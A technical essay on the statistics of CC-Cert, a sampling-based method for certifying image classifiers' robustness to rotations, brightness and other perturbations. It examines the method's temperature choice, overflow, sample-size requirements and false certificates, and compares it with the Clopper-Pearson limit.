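The wide step at the low end has little effect at strict tolerances. $Z$ is never negative, so $M(t)$ is at least 1 and a bound of $\varepsilon$ requires $td \ge \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and the largest possible half-margin of 0.5, $t$ must be at least 18.4, and smaller half-margins require higher temperatures. For the Gaussian photograph, using the nearest temperature on the list raises the exact bound only from $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$.

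At looser tolerances, though, the list can skip the useful temperatures. If $d$ is 0.5 and $Z$ is 1 with probability $10^{-4}$ and 0 otherwise, the exact bound is 0.02 at $t = 9.2$. At $t = 20$ it already exceeds 1, so the evenly spaced list gives no useful bound. A logarithmic list, where each value is a fixed percentage above the last, avoids this.

The pseudocode also computes $e^{tZ}$ and $e^{td}$ separately before dividing. The largest number in double precision is about $e^{709}$, so with $d = 0.25$ the denominator overflows once $t$ passes about 2,840. The experiments use PyTorch, which defaults to single precision. There the limit is about $e^{88}$, and the denominator overflows once $t$ passes about 355.

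The result then depends on $Z$. If only the denominator overflows, the computer divides a finite number by infinity and gets zero, so that repeat gives the image a bound of exactly zero. If the numerator overflows too, the quotient is undefined, and the result depends on how the software handles undefined entries when taking the minimum. Pautov and colleagues mention a code repository in a footnote but give no link, and their pseudocode has no safeguard against overflow.

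The standard remedy is to work with logarithms. If $z$ is the largest of the sampled values in a repeat, then

$$\log Y(t) = t(z - d) + \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t(Z_i - z)}\right).$$

No exponent in the sum is positive and one of them is zero, so the sum lies between 1 and $n$ and cannot overflow. The user then compares $\log Y(t) - \log\delta$ with $\log\varepsilon$. This corrects only the arithmetic, and because it makes the highest temperatures usable, it worsens the problem with selecting the temperature unless the user caps the temperature.

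### The published results

Pautov and colleagues tested 500 random images per experiment from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They compared networks trained in the ordinary way with networks trained on transformed images. Their table labels the second kind "smoothing", after the work the training method comes from, but these networks run once per prediction like any other.

On one Tesla V100 graphics processor, the algorithm took between 30 and 1,000 seconds on MNIST and between 60 and 2,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, depending on the transformation. The paper does not specify whether these times are for one image or all 500. All 500 seems more likely, since 6,000 runs of a small network should take a few seconds.

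The paper calls the share of certified images *probabilistically certified accuracy* (PCA), and the share of images the network labels correctly at all 20 preset values *empirical robust accuracy*. The table gives both, in percent, for some of the experiments.

| Data and change | Training | PCA at $10^{-10}$ | PCA at $10^{-7}$ | PCA at $10^{-4}$ | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | plain | 47.8 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
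| | augmented | 55.4 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast ±40% | plain | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 91.6 |
| | augmented | 67.0 | 72.8 | 74.2 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | plain | 64.6 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| | augmented | 57.4 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | plain | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| | augmented | 57.2 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-10, translation up to 20% | plain | 28.0 | 31.2 | 35.2 | 40.4 |
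| | augmented | 17.8 | 22.4 | 25.6 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10, scale and brightness | plain | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| | augmented | 40.6 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 41.8 |
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | plain | 11.6 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| | augmented | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| MNIST, scale and brightness | plain | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| | augmented | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

Training on transformed images usually raises the certified share. For blur on CIFAR-10 and rotation on MNIST, it turns a network that almost always fails the test into one that mostly passes. But it lowers the certified share for rotation and translation on CIFAR-10. The paper acknowledges these exceptions and leaves them to further research.

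With 500 images, a share near 55% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Because of such sampling error, the plain network's empirical robust accuracy in the contrast experiment, measured on 500 images, is 91.6%, while its ordinary accuracy on the whole test set is 91.18%. Robust accuracy could not exceed ordinary accuracy if both were measured on the same images.

The two measures differ little in most experiments, and Pautov and colleagues conclude from this that their bounds are sufficiently tight. Outside the contrast experiment, the procedure rarely rejects an image that passes the grid, but this can't confirm that the tail probabilities are as small as the bounds indicate. The 6,000 draws would almost surely detect a failure rate of 1%, but neither test can distinguish a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ from one of $10^{-10}$.

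A larger run in the same paper is better evidence. For brightness changes on CIFAR-10 with the augmented network, it used $n = 20{,}000$ draws per repeat, or 600,000 per image, and certified almost 60% of the images at $10^{-7}$, compared with 59.4% at 200 draws per repeat. A single $Z \ge d$ among the 600,000 draws would have ruled out a certificate, and an image with $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d) = 10^{-5}$ has only a 0.25% chance of producing none. The probability is therefore very likely below $10^{-5}$ for most of the certified images, and false certificates at the $10^{-4}$ level were probably rare in the smaller run too. The claims at $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-10}$ still depend on the theorem.

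The two rows in which PCA exceeds empirical accuracy are harder to reconcile with those claims. For scale and brightness with plain training, the procedure certified 52 CIFAR-10 images at $10^{-10}$, but only 51 passed the grid. On MNIST, it certified 67 images and 65 passed. If both measures used the same images, at least three images received a bound below $10^{-10}$ even though the network mislabels them under at least one of the preset changes.

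A network's output varies continuously, so a failure at a single preset change normally has a failing region around it, which has positive probability, unlike an isolated point. This combined change has three parameters, because the two sides of the image scale separately. Suppose the parameters are uniform and independent, and the network fails in one corner covering a twentieth of each parameter's range. The failure probability is then $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$, over a million times the claimed limit, and 6,000 draws would miss the corner 47% of the time. False certificates are therefore a plausible explanation, though a difference of one or two images is weak evidence for them.

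The table also suggests that the code did not use the whole temperature range. In exact arithmetic, an image certified at $10^{-4}$ can lose its certificate at $10^{-10}$ only if its largest $Z$ is within 0.0024 of $d$. For brightness with plain training, 37 of the 500 images lost their certificates, far more than should fall in such a narrow band. Overflow may explain this. If the code used single precision and ignored temperatures at which $e^{td}$ overflowed, the highest usable temperature for $d = 0.5$ would be about 177, and a certificate at $10^{-10}$ would require a margin of at least 0.10.

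A lower temperature cap would have made the published certificates safer than the pseudocode implies. Someone who reimplements the method with correct arithmetic should therefore expect both more certificates and more false certificates than the paper reports.

### CC-Cert as a measure for pruned networks

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CC-Cert among the approaches for discrete or black-box settings. In January 2026, He and Chen used it as the main robustness measure for C-SAM, their pruning method. Their perturbations change an image's meaning rather than its geometry. A generative model adds a smile to a face or golden sunlight to a picture of a flower, and for CIFAR-10 they blend in fog. The strength of the change is the random parameter.

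They certified 100 images per experiment at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$, with $n = 100$ draws, 10 repeats and the same safety factor of 0.9. Their 500 temperatures cover the same range as in the original paper but on a logarithmic scale, with steps of about 4%, which removes the gap at the low end. At $C_v = 1$, the theorem limits the chance of an underestimate to $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1% per image. (Their appendix defines $C_v$ as the variance divided by the mean. A user who checks the condition should divide the standard deviation by the mean instead, as the proof requires.)

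The range still extends to 10,000, so the temperature selection has the same flaw. A single $Z \ge d$ among 100 draws puts the bound above 0.011, so an image can pass only if none of its 1,000 draws reaches $d$, in which case it almost always passes. An image with $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d) = 0.2\%$, twice the tolerance, would have no such draw in 13.5% of runs, far more often than the theorem's 0.1%.

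The next table gives the certified share for ResNet-18, a standard network, trained with the larger of two sets of extra transformed images. "Smallest weights" removes the weights with the lowest magnitude. HYDRA selects what to remove using a loss that penalises worst-case pixel changes. S²-SAM fine-tunes a pruned network so that small changes to its weights have little effect on the loss.

| Network | Weights removed | Faces | Flowers | CIFAR-10 with fog |
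|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | none | 71% | 81% | 86% |
| Smallest weights | 50% | 66% | 55% | 56% |
| HYDRA | 50% | 48% | 64% | 64% |
| S²-SAM | 50% | 55% | 76% | 21% |
| C-SAM | 50% | 74% | 91% | 82% |
| C-SAM | 70% | 63% | 90% | 67% |

C-SAM has the highest share among the networks pruned by half, usually by a wide margin. The evidence that it also beats the unpruned network is weaker. It leads by three images out of 100 on faces and trails by four with fog. With so few images, a share near 74% has a standard error of more than 4 points. On GoogLeNet, another standard network, the differences on faces are too large to be due to chance. C-SAM reached 49%, the unpruned network 22%, and the network pruned by magnitude 7%.

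Some of C-SAM's gain may come from how PCA is measured. A network can satisfy the training penalty on the ratio of $Z$ to $d$ partly by sharpening its softmax, which can raise PCA without changing any labels. The adversarially trained networks in the same experiments may show the reverse effect. With fog, the unpruned one labels 75% of unperturbed test images correctly but has a PCA of only 1%. He and Chen attribute such low figures to the difference between pixel noise and changes of meaning. But adversarial training also tends to make a network less confident, which lowers $d$, so many images may fail the certificate even though their labels stay the same. Counting how often the label changes in the 1,000 draws would separate the two explanations and would take no extra runs of the network.

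## How many samples the estimated bound needs

The theorem behind CC-Cert limits the chance of an underestimate to about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ if $C_v$, the coefficient of variation of $e^{tZ}$, is about 1. But $C_v$ depends on the temperature, and a temperature that makes the Chernoff-Cramér bound small also makes $C_v$ large. For many distributions, the number of draws needed is then roughly the reciprocal of the bound, so a bound of $10^{-4}$ requires on the order of 10,000 draws.

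### The coefficient of variation at a useful temperature

The variance of $e^{tZ}$ is $M(2t) - M(t)^2$, a fact that Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2018), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, use to find where ordinary error bars fail. Dividing by $M(t)^2$ gives

$$C_v^2 + 1 = \frac{M(2t)}{M(t)^2}.$$

For a Gaussian $Z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the right-hand side is $e^{\sigma^2t^2}$. The best temperature is $t = s/\sigma$, where $s$ is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, so $C_v^2 + 1 = e^{s^2}$. The bound is $e^{-s^2/2}$, so $C_v^2 + 1$ equals the bound to the power $-2$. For a bound of $10^{-4}$, $C_v^2$ is about $10^8$, not 1. The theorem's condition on the sample size, $n > C_v^2/(1-\delta)^2$, would require ten billion draws per average, whereas CC-Cert uses 200.

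The Gaussian is not a special case in this respect. Write $b(t) = e^{-td}M(t)$ for the bound at temperature $t$. The identity above gives

$$b(2t) = (C_v^2 + 1)\,b(t)^2.$$

If $t$ is the best temperature, doubling it cannot lower the bound, so $b(2t) \ge b(t)$ and therefore $C_v^2 + 1 \ge 1/b(t)$. For any distribution of $Z$, a bound of $10^{-4}$ at the best temperature means $C_v$ is at least about 100. At that temperature, $C_v$ can be as low as 1 only if the bound is at least one half.

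A user could use a lower temperature, where $C_v$ is 1, but the bound would be looser. For the photograph with a roughly Gaussian $Z$ (mean 0.10, standard deviation 0.04, $d = 0.25$), that temperature is about 21 and the exact bound is 0.062, compared with $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ at the best temperature of 93.75. To reach $10^{-4}$ with $C_v = 1$, the threshold would have to be 11.5 standard deviations above the mean.

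Choosing the temperature before sampling fixes the selection problem but does not restore the theorem's guarantee. At $t = 93.75$, $C_v$ is about 1,130 for this photograph, and the theorem's limit on the chance of a shortfall is 99.99%. The true chance is much smaller. A single draw 3.26 standard deviations above the mean is enough to lift one of the 30 averages to 90% of its expected value, and 6,000 draws include such a draw in 96.5% of runs. The reported bound therefore falls below the exact one in at most 3.5% of runs. This limit is far above $5 \times 10^{-15}$ but far below 99.99%, so the variance must be a poor guide to the sample size.

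### When one draw makes up most of the average

The outcomes that contribute most to $M(t)$ are a better guide to how many samples are needed. The share of $M(t)$ that comes from any range of $Z$ is the probability of that range under the tilted distribution, which gives each outcome $z$ the extra weight $e^{tz}/M(t)$. At the best temperature, the tilted distribution has mean $d$. For a Gaussian, half of $M(t)$ then comes from outcomes with $Z \ge d$, and a sample without such outcomes misses that half.

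With CC-Cert's published settings, a single draw with $Z \ge d$ rules out a certificate at any tolerance in the paper's experiments. Every certificate therefore comes from a sample with no such draws. If $Z$ can reach $d$, however, these draws contribute a substantial part of $M(t)$ at the best temperature.

At higher temperatures, the largest sampled value $z$ dominates the average of $e^{tZ_i}$ over $n$ draws. The average approaches $e^{tz}/n$, so its logarithm approaches $tz - \log n$, a straight line in $t$. Rohwer and colleagues call this the linearisation effect. The line is an artefact of the sample whenever $Z$ can take larger values than $z$. In their test with 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian, the estimated logarithm of the moment generating function followed the true curve up to a critical temperature, then followed such a line instead.

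The reliability of the estimate depends on the temperature. Below half the critical temperature, the estimate has roughly Gaussian errors, so ordinary error bars work. Between half the critical temperature and the critical temperature, the estimate still converges, but the error bars are wrong. Above the critical temperature, the estimate carries no useful information. For Gaussian tails, the critical temperature grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, so doubling it requires raising the sample size to the fourth power.

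Boundedness makes the estimate more reliable only once the sample has reached the top of the variable's range. Rohwer and colleagues report that the problem largely disappears for bounded variables, and $Z$ is bounded. In their example, a variable is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and 20 draws give accurate estimates at every temperature because they almost always include both a 0 and a 1. If the probability of a 1 were $10^{-4}$, 20 draws would include no 1s in 99.8% of runs. For a rare failure, reaching the top of the range takes about as many draws as it takes to see the failure.

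A simple diagnostic is the largest term's share of the sum,

$$r(t) = \frac{e^{tz}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{tZ_i}}.$$

Ragone and Bouchet (2019), in *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models*, treat the estimate as unreliable at temperatures where the largest sample supplies more than 50% of the sum, a threshold they call arbitrary. The four rotations in the earlier example fail this test at $t = 40$, where the largest $Z$ supplies 94% of the sum. For CC-Cert, the rule would cap the temperatures, usually far below 10,000.

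The largest term's average share of the sum is a better warning of too few samples than the estimated variance. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) tested both on 100 flips of a fair coin, reweighted to resemble a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. This is the tilting behind the Chernoff bound on the probability of at least 70 heads. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, even where the actual error was large, while the largest term's average share correctly flagged the smaller samples as inadequate. The paper also proves that this share must be small when the estimate is accurate, but a small share does not guarantee accuracy. The counterexample, a distribution with one rare and very heavy outcome, is the case that matters most for certification.

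### Sample size and the rate function

Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting draws from another. Estimating $M(t)$ is a problem of this kind. The weights $e^{tZ_i}/M(t)$ turn draws of $Z$ into a stand-in for the tilted distribution, and the estimate of $M(t)$ is accurate when these weights average about 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, in a fairly general setting, this takes about $e^D$ draws. Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the tilted distribution from the original one, the average under the tilted distribution of the logarithm of the weight:

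$$D = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\log\frac{e^{tZ}}{M(t)}\right] = t\,\mathbb{E}_t[Z] - \log M(t).$$

At the best temperature, $\mathbb{E}_t[Z] = d$, so $D = td - \log M(t)$, which is the rate function $I(d)$. The bound is $e^{-I(d)}$, so the required sample size $e^D$ is its reciprocal.

The table compares this figure with $C_v^2$, the scale of sample size that the variance suggests, at the best temperature for four distributions.

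| Distribution | True tail | Exact bound | $C_v^2$ | $e^D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian photograph | $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.3 \times 10^6$ | 1,130 |
| Gaussian with a bound of $10^{-4}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^8$ | 10,000 |
| 70 or more heads in 100 fair flips | $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.8 \times 10^6$ | 3,700 |
| 0 or 1, $d = 1/2$ | $10^{-4}$ | 0.02 | 2,500 | 50 |

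Certifying a tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires a bound of at most $\varepsilon$, which takes something like $1/\varepsilon$ draws. A bound of $10^{-10}$ would need about ten billion. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses only the number of failures. CC-Cert also uses the distribution of $Z$, and Pautov and colleagues argue that it therefore needs fewer samples. But the part of the distribution that determines $M(t)$ lies around $d$, and reaching it takes nearly as many draws as observing the rare event itself.

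The estimate $e^D$ is accurate only on a logarithmic scale, and only if the logarithm of the weight varies little compared with $D$ under the tilted distribution. For a Gaussian with a bound of $10^{-4}$, $D$ is 9.2 and the standard deviation of the log-weight is 4.3. Lowering or raising the exponent by one standard deviation gives a sample size of about 140 or 730,000. The theorem's error terms allow an even wider range. Under its version for exponential weights, guaranteeing an average relative error of 10% means multiplying $e^D$ by at least $e^{40 \times 4.3}$. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find the best error terms, and the result is more useful for showing how the sample size scales than for choosing one.

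The last row of the table is a case without concentration. The tilted distribution puts half its mass on 1, where the weight is about 5,000, and half on 0, where it is about one half. The formula gives 50 draws, but 99.5% of samples that size contain no 1, and they give an estimate of $M(t)$ that is half the true value. An accurate estimate needs well over 10,000 draws. With a million equally likely outcomes instead of 10,000, this would be almost exactly Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, in which the largest term's share looks reassuring until the sample includes the heavy outcome.

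*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logarithmic estimate with an exact condition. Over a sequence of ever harder problems, the ratio of the estimate to the true value tends to 1 if and only if the weight of a draw from the tilted distribution, divided by $n$, tends to zero in probability. The paper states the theorem for the probability of an event, but taking the event to be the whole space gives the case of $M(t)$. For the variable that is 0 or 1, slightly blurred so that it has a density, the condition requires $n$ to be much larger than the reciprocal of the failure probability, which is correct.

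For a Gaussian, the condition shows that $n = e^D$ draws are too few, because half of the tilted distribution has weights above $n$. Multiplying the sample size by $e^{cs}$ is still not enough in the limit for any fixed $c$, because a constant fraction of the tilted distribution has weights above the new $n$. The logarithm of the extra factor has to grow faster than $s$.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a necessary condition that holds for finite samples. For a bound of $10^{-4}$, it implies that a sample of fewer than about 1,590 draws has at least an even chance of either overestimating $M(t)$ by more than 10% or misestimating $D$ by more than 1. This is because the divergence computed from $n$ weights can never exceed $\log n$.

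That fact also shows where CC-Cert's tiny bounds come from. Let $\hat{D}$ be the divergence exhibited by one sample and $\bar{z}_t$ the sample mean after tilting. Then the estimated bound $Y(t)$, before division by the safety factor, satisfies

$$-\log Y(t) = \hat{D} + t(d - \bar{z}_t), \qquad \hat{D} \le \log n.$$

For a bound of $10^{-10}$, the two terms must add up to $\ln 10^{10} \approx 23$. With 200 draws, $\hat{D}$ contributes at most $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. The other 17.7 or more must come from the temperature $t$ times the distance between the data and the threshold. This product grows without limit as $t$ rises, and it gives no evidence about whether larger values of $Z$ exist.

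Users can't rely on the sample to check $C_v$ before applying the theorem, because a sample too small to estimate $M(t)$ is usually far too small to reveal that $C_v$ is large. By Sanz-Alonso's definitions, $C_v^2$ is another divergence between the tilted and original distributions, the $\chi^2$ divergence, and his condition for it is stricter. If $C_v^2$ is $10^8$, then with fewer than about 40 million draws there is at least an even chance that the sample either overestimates $M(t)$ by more than 10% or misses the second moment of the weights by more than half.

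### A limit for every sampling procedure

The results above concern estimates of $M(t)$. A short proof shows that, without assumptions about the network, no other method could certify more from the same draws.

Consider any procedure that draws $N$ random perturbations and uses the classifier's outputs to decide whether to certify $p \le \varepsilon$. Suppose that it certifies some classifier that never fails on this image with probability $\gamma$. Let a second classifier behave identically except on a set of perturbations with total probability $q$ slightly above $\varepsilon$, where it fails. A certificate for the second classifier is false because its failure probability exceeds $\varepsilon$.

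With probability $(1-q)^N$, none of the $N$ draws lands in the failing set. The harmless classifier would have produced exactly the same outputs on these draws. Whether a draw lands in the set can still affect which perturbations the sample contains, so to make the two cases identical in every respect, let the perturbation have one extra random part that the procedure does not observe and that alone decides whether the classifier fails. The draws then have the same distribution as for the harmless classifier, and the procedure certifies with probability $\gamma$. Letting $q$ shrink to $\varepsilon$ gives

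$$\alpha \ge \gamma\,(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

The argument holds whatever the procedure computes from the outputs, so it covers procedures that use $Z$, signed margins, logits or several temperatures. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the procedure needs at least about $\log(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon$ draws, which is 69,000 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $\alpha = 10^{-3}$. A procedure that certifies only half of its runs on harmless data still needs 62,000.

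CC-Cert and the version of it that He and Chen used for C-SAM always certify an image whose $Z$ is constant and well below $d$, so $\gamma = 1$. The table compares the error rate guaranteed by the theorem when $C_v$ is 1 (in the papers' looser form, $2^{-k}$) with the smallest error rate possible without assumptions.

| Procedure | Draws | Tolerance | Promised $\alpha$ | Smallest possible $\alpha$ |
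|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Cert | 6,000 | $10^{-4}$ | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.55 |
| CC-Cert | 6,000 | $10^{-7}$ | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.9994 |
| CC-Cert | 6,000 | $10^{-10}$ | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.9999994 |
| CC-Cert, larger run | 600,000 | $10^{-7}$ | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.94 |
| C-SAM evaluation | 1,000 | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 0.37 |

At the promised error rate of $2^{-30}$, 6,000 samples cannot support any tolerance below about $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$. Even the larger run cannot support one below $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$, but Pautov and colleagues interpret it as showing, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-30}$, that almost 60% of the images have failure probabilities below $10^{-7}$.

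These error rates are for the worst classifier for each procedure, so most of the published certificates may well be true. But $\alpha$ is supposed to bound the error rate for every input whose failure probability exceeds $\varepsilon$, and a user who already knew that an input's failure probability was at most $\varepsilon$ would have little need for the certificate.

### A false certificate at $10^{-10}$

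The procedure can go wrong, as in the following example. Suppose that $d = 0.4$ and that $Z$ is 0.9 on a bad set of angles with total probability $10^{-4}$ and 0.05 at all other angles. A two-class network could produce these values by outputting (0.90, 0.10) on the upright photograph, (0, 1) in the bad set and (0.85, 0.15) at all other angles. The failure probability is then $10^{-4}$.

All 6,000 draws miss the bad set with probability $0.9999^{6000}$, or 0.55. When they do, every sampled $Z$ is 0.05 and the reported bound at temperature $t$ is $e^{-0.35t}/0.9$, which is below $10^{-10}$ for any temperature above 66. So in more than half of all runs, the procedure reports a bound at least a million times smaller than the true failure probability. The exact Chernoff-Cramér bound for this image is 0.044, which is too large to certify it at any of the published tolerances.

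The theorem's proof is correct, but the assumption that $C_v$ is about 1 fails. If $Z$ takes its largest value with probability $q$, $C_v^2$ approaches $(1-q)/q$ at high temperatures, so here $C_v$ is about 100. With that value, the theorem's formula gives an upper limit of 99.4% on the chance of a shortfall, which is valid but too weak to be useful. The failed assumption can't be detected from a sample that misses the bad set. The estimated $C_v$ is then exactly zero, and because all the terms are equal, the largest term's share of each sum is 1/200, so the 50% diagnostic passes at every temperature.

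In exact arithmetic, certification at $10^{-10}$ only tests whether the largest $Z$ lies about 0.002 below the threshold. The rest of the sample hardly affects the decision, and the result would be the same whether the 6,000 values were spread from 0 to 0.39 or were all equal.

### A confidence limit on the moment generating function

A valid certificate has to allow for values of $Z$ that the sample missed. Hoeffding's inequality does this without any condition on $C_v$. Since $Z$ lies between 0 and 1, $e^{tZ}$ lies between 1 and $e^t$. For a temperature fixed in advance, and with $\hat{M}(t)$ for the average of $e^{tZ}$ over all $N$ draws,

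$$M(t) \le \hat{M}(t) + (e^t - 1)\,h, \qquad h = \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2N}},$$

with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Multiplying the right-hand side by $e^{-td}$ gives an upper limit on $p$ with a genuine error rate $\alpha$, as long as the classifier labels the original correctly.

The price is severe. With 6,000 draws and $\alpha = 0.001$, $h$ is 0.024. The most favourable data possible are $Z = 0$ in every draw and $d = 1/2$, for which the limit is

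$$(1-h)\,e^{-t/2} + h\,e^{t/2}.$$

Its smallest value, at $t = 3.7$, is $2\sqrt{h(1-h)}$, or about 0.31, and no real image could give a smaller one. A user choosing among 500 temperatures after seeing the data can divide $\alpha$ by 500, which raises the best case to 0.36. Reaching $10^{-4}$ at one fixed temperature would take about $5.5 \times 10^{17}$ draws.

Part of the loss comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the agreement among the draws. A sharper inequality can recover only some of it. If all 6,000 values of $Z$ are zero, the data are still compatible, at $\alpha = 0.001$, with a variable that is 1 with probability just under 0.00115. A valid limit on $M(t)$ has to cover that variable, whose Chernoff-Cramér bound is 0.068. Even with the best possible confidence limit on $M(t)$, certifying $10^{-4}$ would therefore take about 2.8 billion draws, all with $Z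 = 0$. Applied directly to the same 6,000 draws, which contain no failures, the Clopper-Pearson bound limits $p$ to 0.00115. Using the moment generating function instead gives a bound of roughly twice the square root of that limit.

Replacing $Z$ with $\min(Z, d)$ removes the square root. The capped variable's exponential lies between 1 and $e^{td}$, so after multiplying by $e^{-td}$ the allowance for error is at most $h$ at any temperature $t$. As $t$ grows, the whole limit approaches $h$ plus the observed share of draws with $Z \ge d$. This sum is 0.024 if no draw reaches $d$. But for large $t$ the method only counts how often $Z$ reaches $d$, and it uses a weaker inequality than Clopper-Pearson.

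### Assumptions that would justify extrapolation

The assumption-free limit allows for a classifier that fails at any perturbation, even when neighbouring perturbations give no warning. Real networks don't behave this way, and the defence of CC-Cert has to be that if $Z$ stays far below $d$ throughout a sample, that is evidence about the perturbations between the draws. This is reasonable, but it relies on assumptions that the published theorem doesn't contain.

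One such assumption is smoothness. Suppose that $Z$ changes by at most 0.1 per degree of rotation and that every sampled value is below $d - 0.05$. If the classifier failed at any angle, $Z$ would exceed $d - 0.05$ on a band of at least 0.5° next to that angle, and a uniform draw from a range of 20° would land in that band with probability at least 2.5%. All of 300 draws would miss it with probability at most $0.975^{300}$, or about 0.0005. So 300 draws are enough to conclude that the classifier fails at no angle in the range, which is stronger than showing that its failure probability is below some tolerance.

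The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of parameters grows. If a combined change has three parameters and the region takes up 2.5% of each parameter's range, the region's probability is $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$, and all 6,000 draws miss it 91% of the time. This argument also doesn't use the exponential, only the largest $Z$ and the limit on how fast $Z$ can change.

Sampling can refute an assumed limit on the rate of change but cannot prove it, because it can miss a narrow spike. A spike 0.001° wide has probability $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so 6,000 draws miss it in 74% of runs. The limit has to be derived from the network's weights, using a Lipschitz constant or linear bounds, which are often too loose to help for deep networks.

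The other kind of assumption concerns the shape of the tail. The logit margin should be close to Gaussian for independent noise on thousands of pixels and a nearly linear response, but there is no such reason to expect this for a rotation. If $Z$ for the photograph were known to be Gaussian, the user could legitimately save samples by estimating its mean and standard deviation and extrapolating to the tail. With 200 draws, the distance to the threshold would be 3.75 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.2. Reducing this distance by three standard errors gives a tail probability of $8 \times 10^{-4}$. With 6,000 draws, the same allowance gives $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, against a true value of $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$.

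Other tails behave differently, and the user can't tell from the estimated moment generating function which kind of tail they have. The estimate is a finite sum of exponentials, so it is finite at every temperature even if $M(t)$ is infinite. Rohwer and colleagues draw 1,000 values from an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which $M(t)$ is infinite when $t \geq 1$. The estimated rate function is accurate up to twice the mean and has very large errors beyond it. The probability of exceeding twice the mean is 13.5%, so the estimate becomes unreliable well before events are rare. Power-law tails are worse because $M(t)$ is infinite at every positive temperature. Neither kind of tail can occur exactly for $Z$, which is bounded, but both can occur for margins computed from logits.

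In a climate study, Ragone and Bouchet estimated the same kind of function for European surface temperature, averaged over three years at a time, from 1,000 simulated years. Their direct estimates became unreliable before any departure from a Gaussian could show. They then used an algorithm that steers the simulation towards warm periods, and found that the function stayed very close to Gaussian well beyond the range of the direct estimates. Assuming a Gaussian tail would have been right in this case, but they could confirm that only by sampling the tail. They also warn that an estimate can look well behaved and still converge to a wrong value.

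For a classifier, 6,000 draws can test a proposed distribution shape down to probabilities of perhaps one in a thousand. A sample of this size can miss rarer deviations. For example, if a Gaussian is modified to have a $10^{-4}$ chance of a large jump on each draw, 55% of such samples will contain no jump and be indistinguishable from samples of the original Gaussian.

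## Counting failures and sampling rare ones

To bound $p$ by counting failures, the user draws $n$ perturbations, counts the $k$ that the classifier mislabels, and computes an upper limit on $p$ from $n$ and $k$. This requires no half-margin, temperature or assumption about the tail of $Z$. When there are no failures, it takes exactly the minimum number of draws possible without assumptions, so another method can use fewer only if it assumes something about the network. Other methods change where the draws fall so that failures occur more often. They can estimate tiny probabilities very accurately, but an accurate estimate alone does not certify an upper limit on $p$.

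### The Clopper-Pearson limit

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the exact limit in 1934. The number of failures in $n$ independent draws has a binomial distribution. After $k$ failures, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is $\alpha$. If the true $p$ is above this limit, the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is less than $\alpha$. The limit therefore falls below the true $p$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

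With no failures, the limit is the solution of $(1-p)^n = \alpha$, which is $p = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ takes 29,956 draws at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 69,075 at $\alpha = 0.001$. Making the error rate $\alpha$ 50 times smaller therefore slightly more than doubles the number of draws, whereas making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies it by ten.

A test that allows no failures rejects many good images. An image with $p = 10^{-5}$, a tenth of the allowed failure probability, gets through 69,075 draws without a failure only half the time. If the user instead draws 165,000 perturbations and allows up to five failures, $\alpha$ stays below 0.001 and the same image passes about 99% of the time.

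The user has to fix the number of draws and the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose someone sees one failure in 69,075 draws and continues to about 92,300, where a single failure would be acceptable. A bad image then has two chances to pass, so the error rate can be as high as 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

### Chernoff's method on the count

The count is a sum of $n$ independent variables that are each 0 or 1, which is the case that Chernoff's method suits best. The moment generating function is also known for every $p$, so there is nothing to estimate. For $k/n$ below $p$, the method gives

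$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at most } k \text{ failures}) \le e^{-n D(k/n,\,p)}, \qquad D(a, p) = a\log\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}.$$

$D(a,p)$ is the relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $p$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit on $p$.

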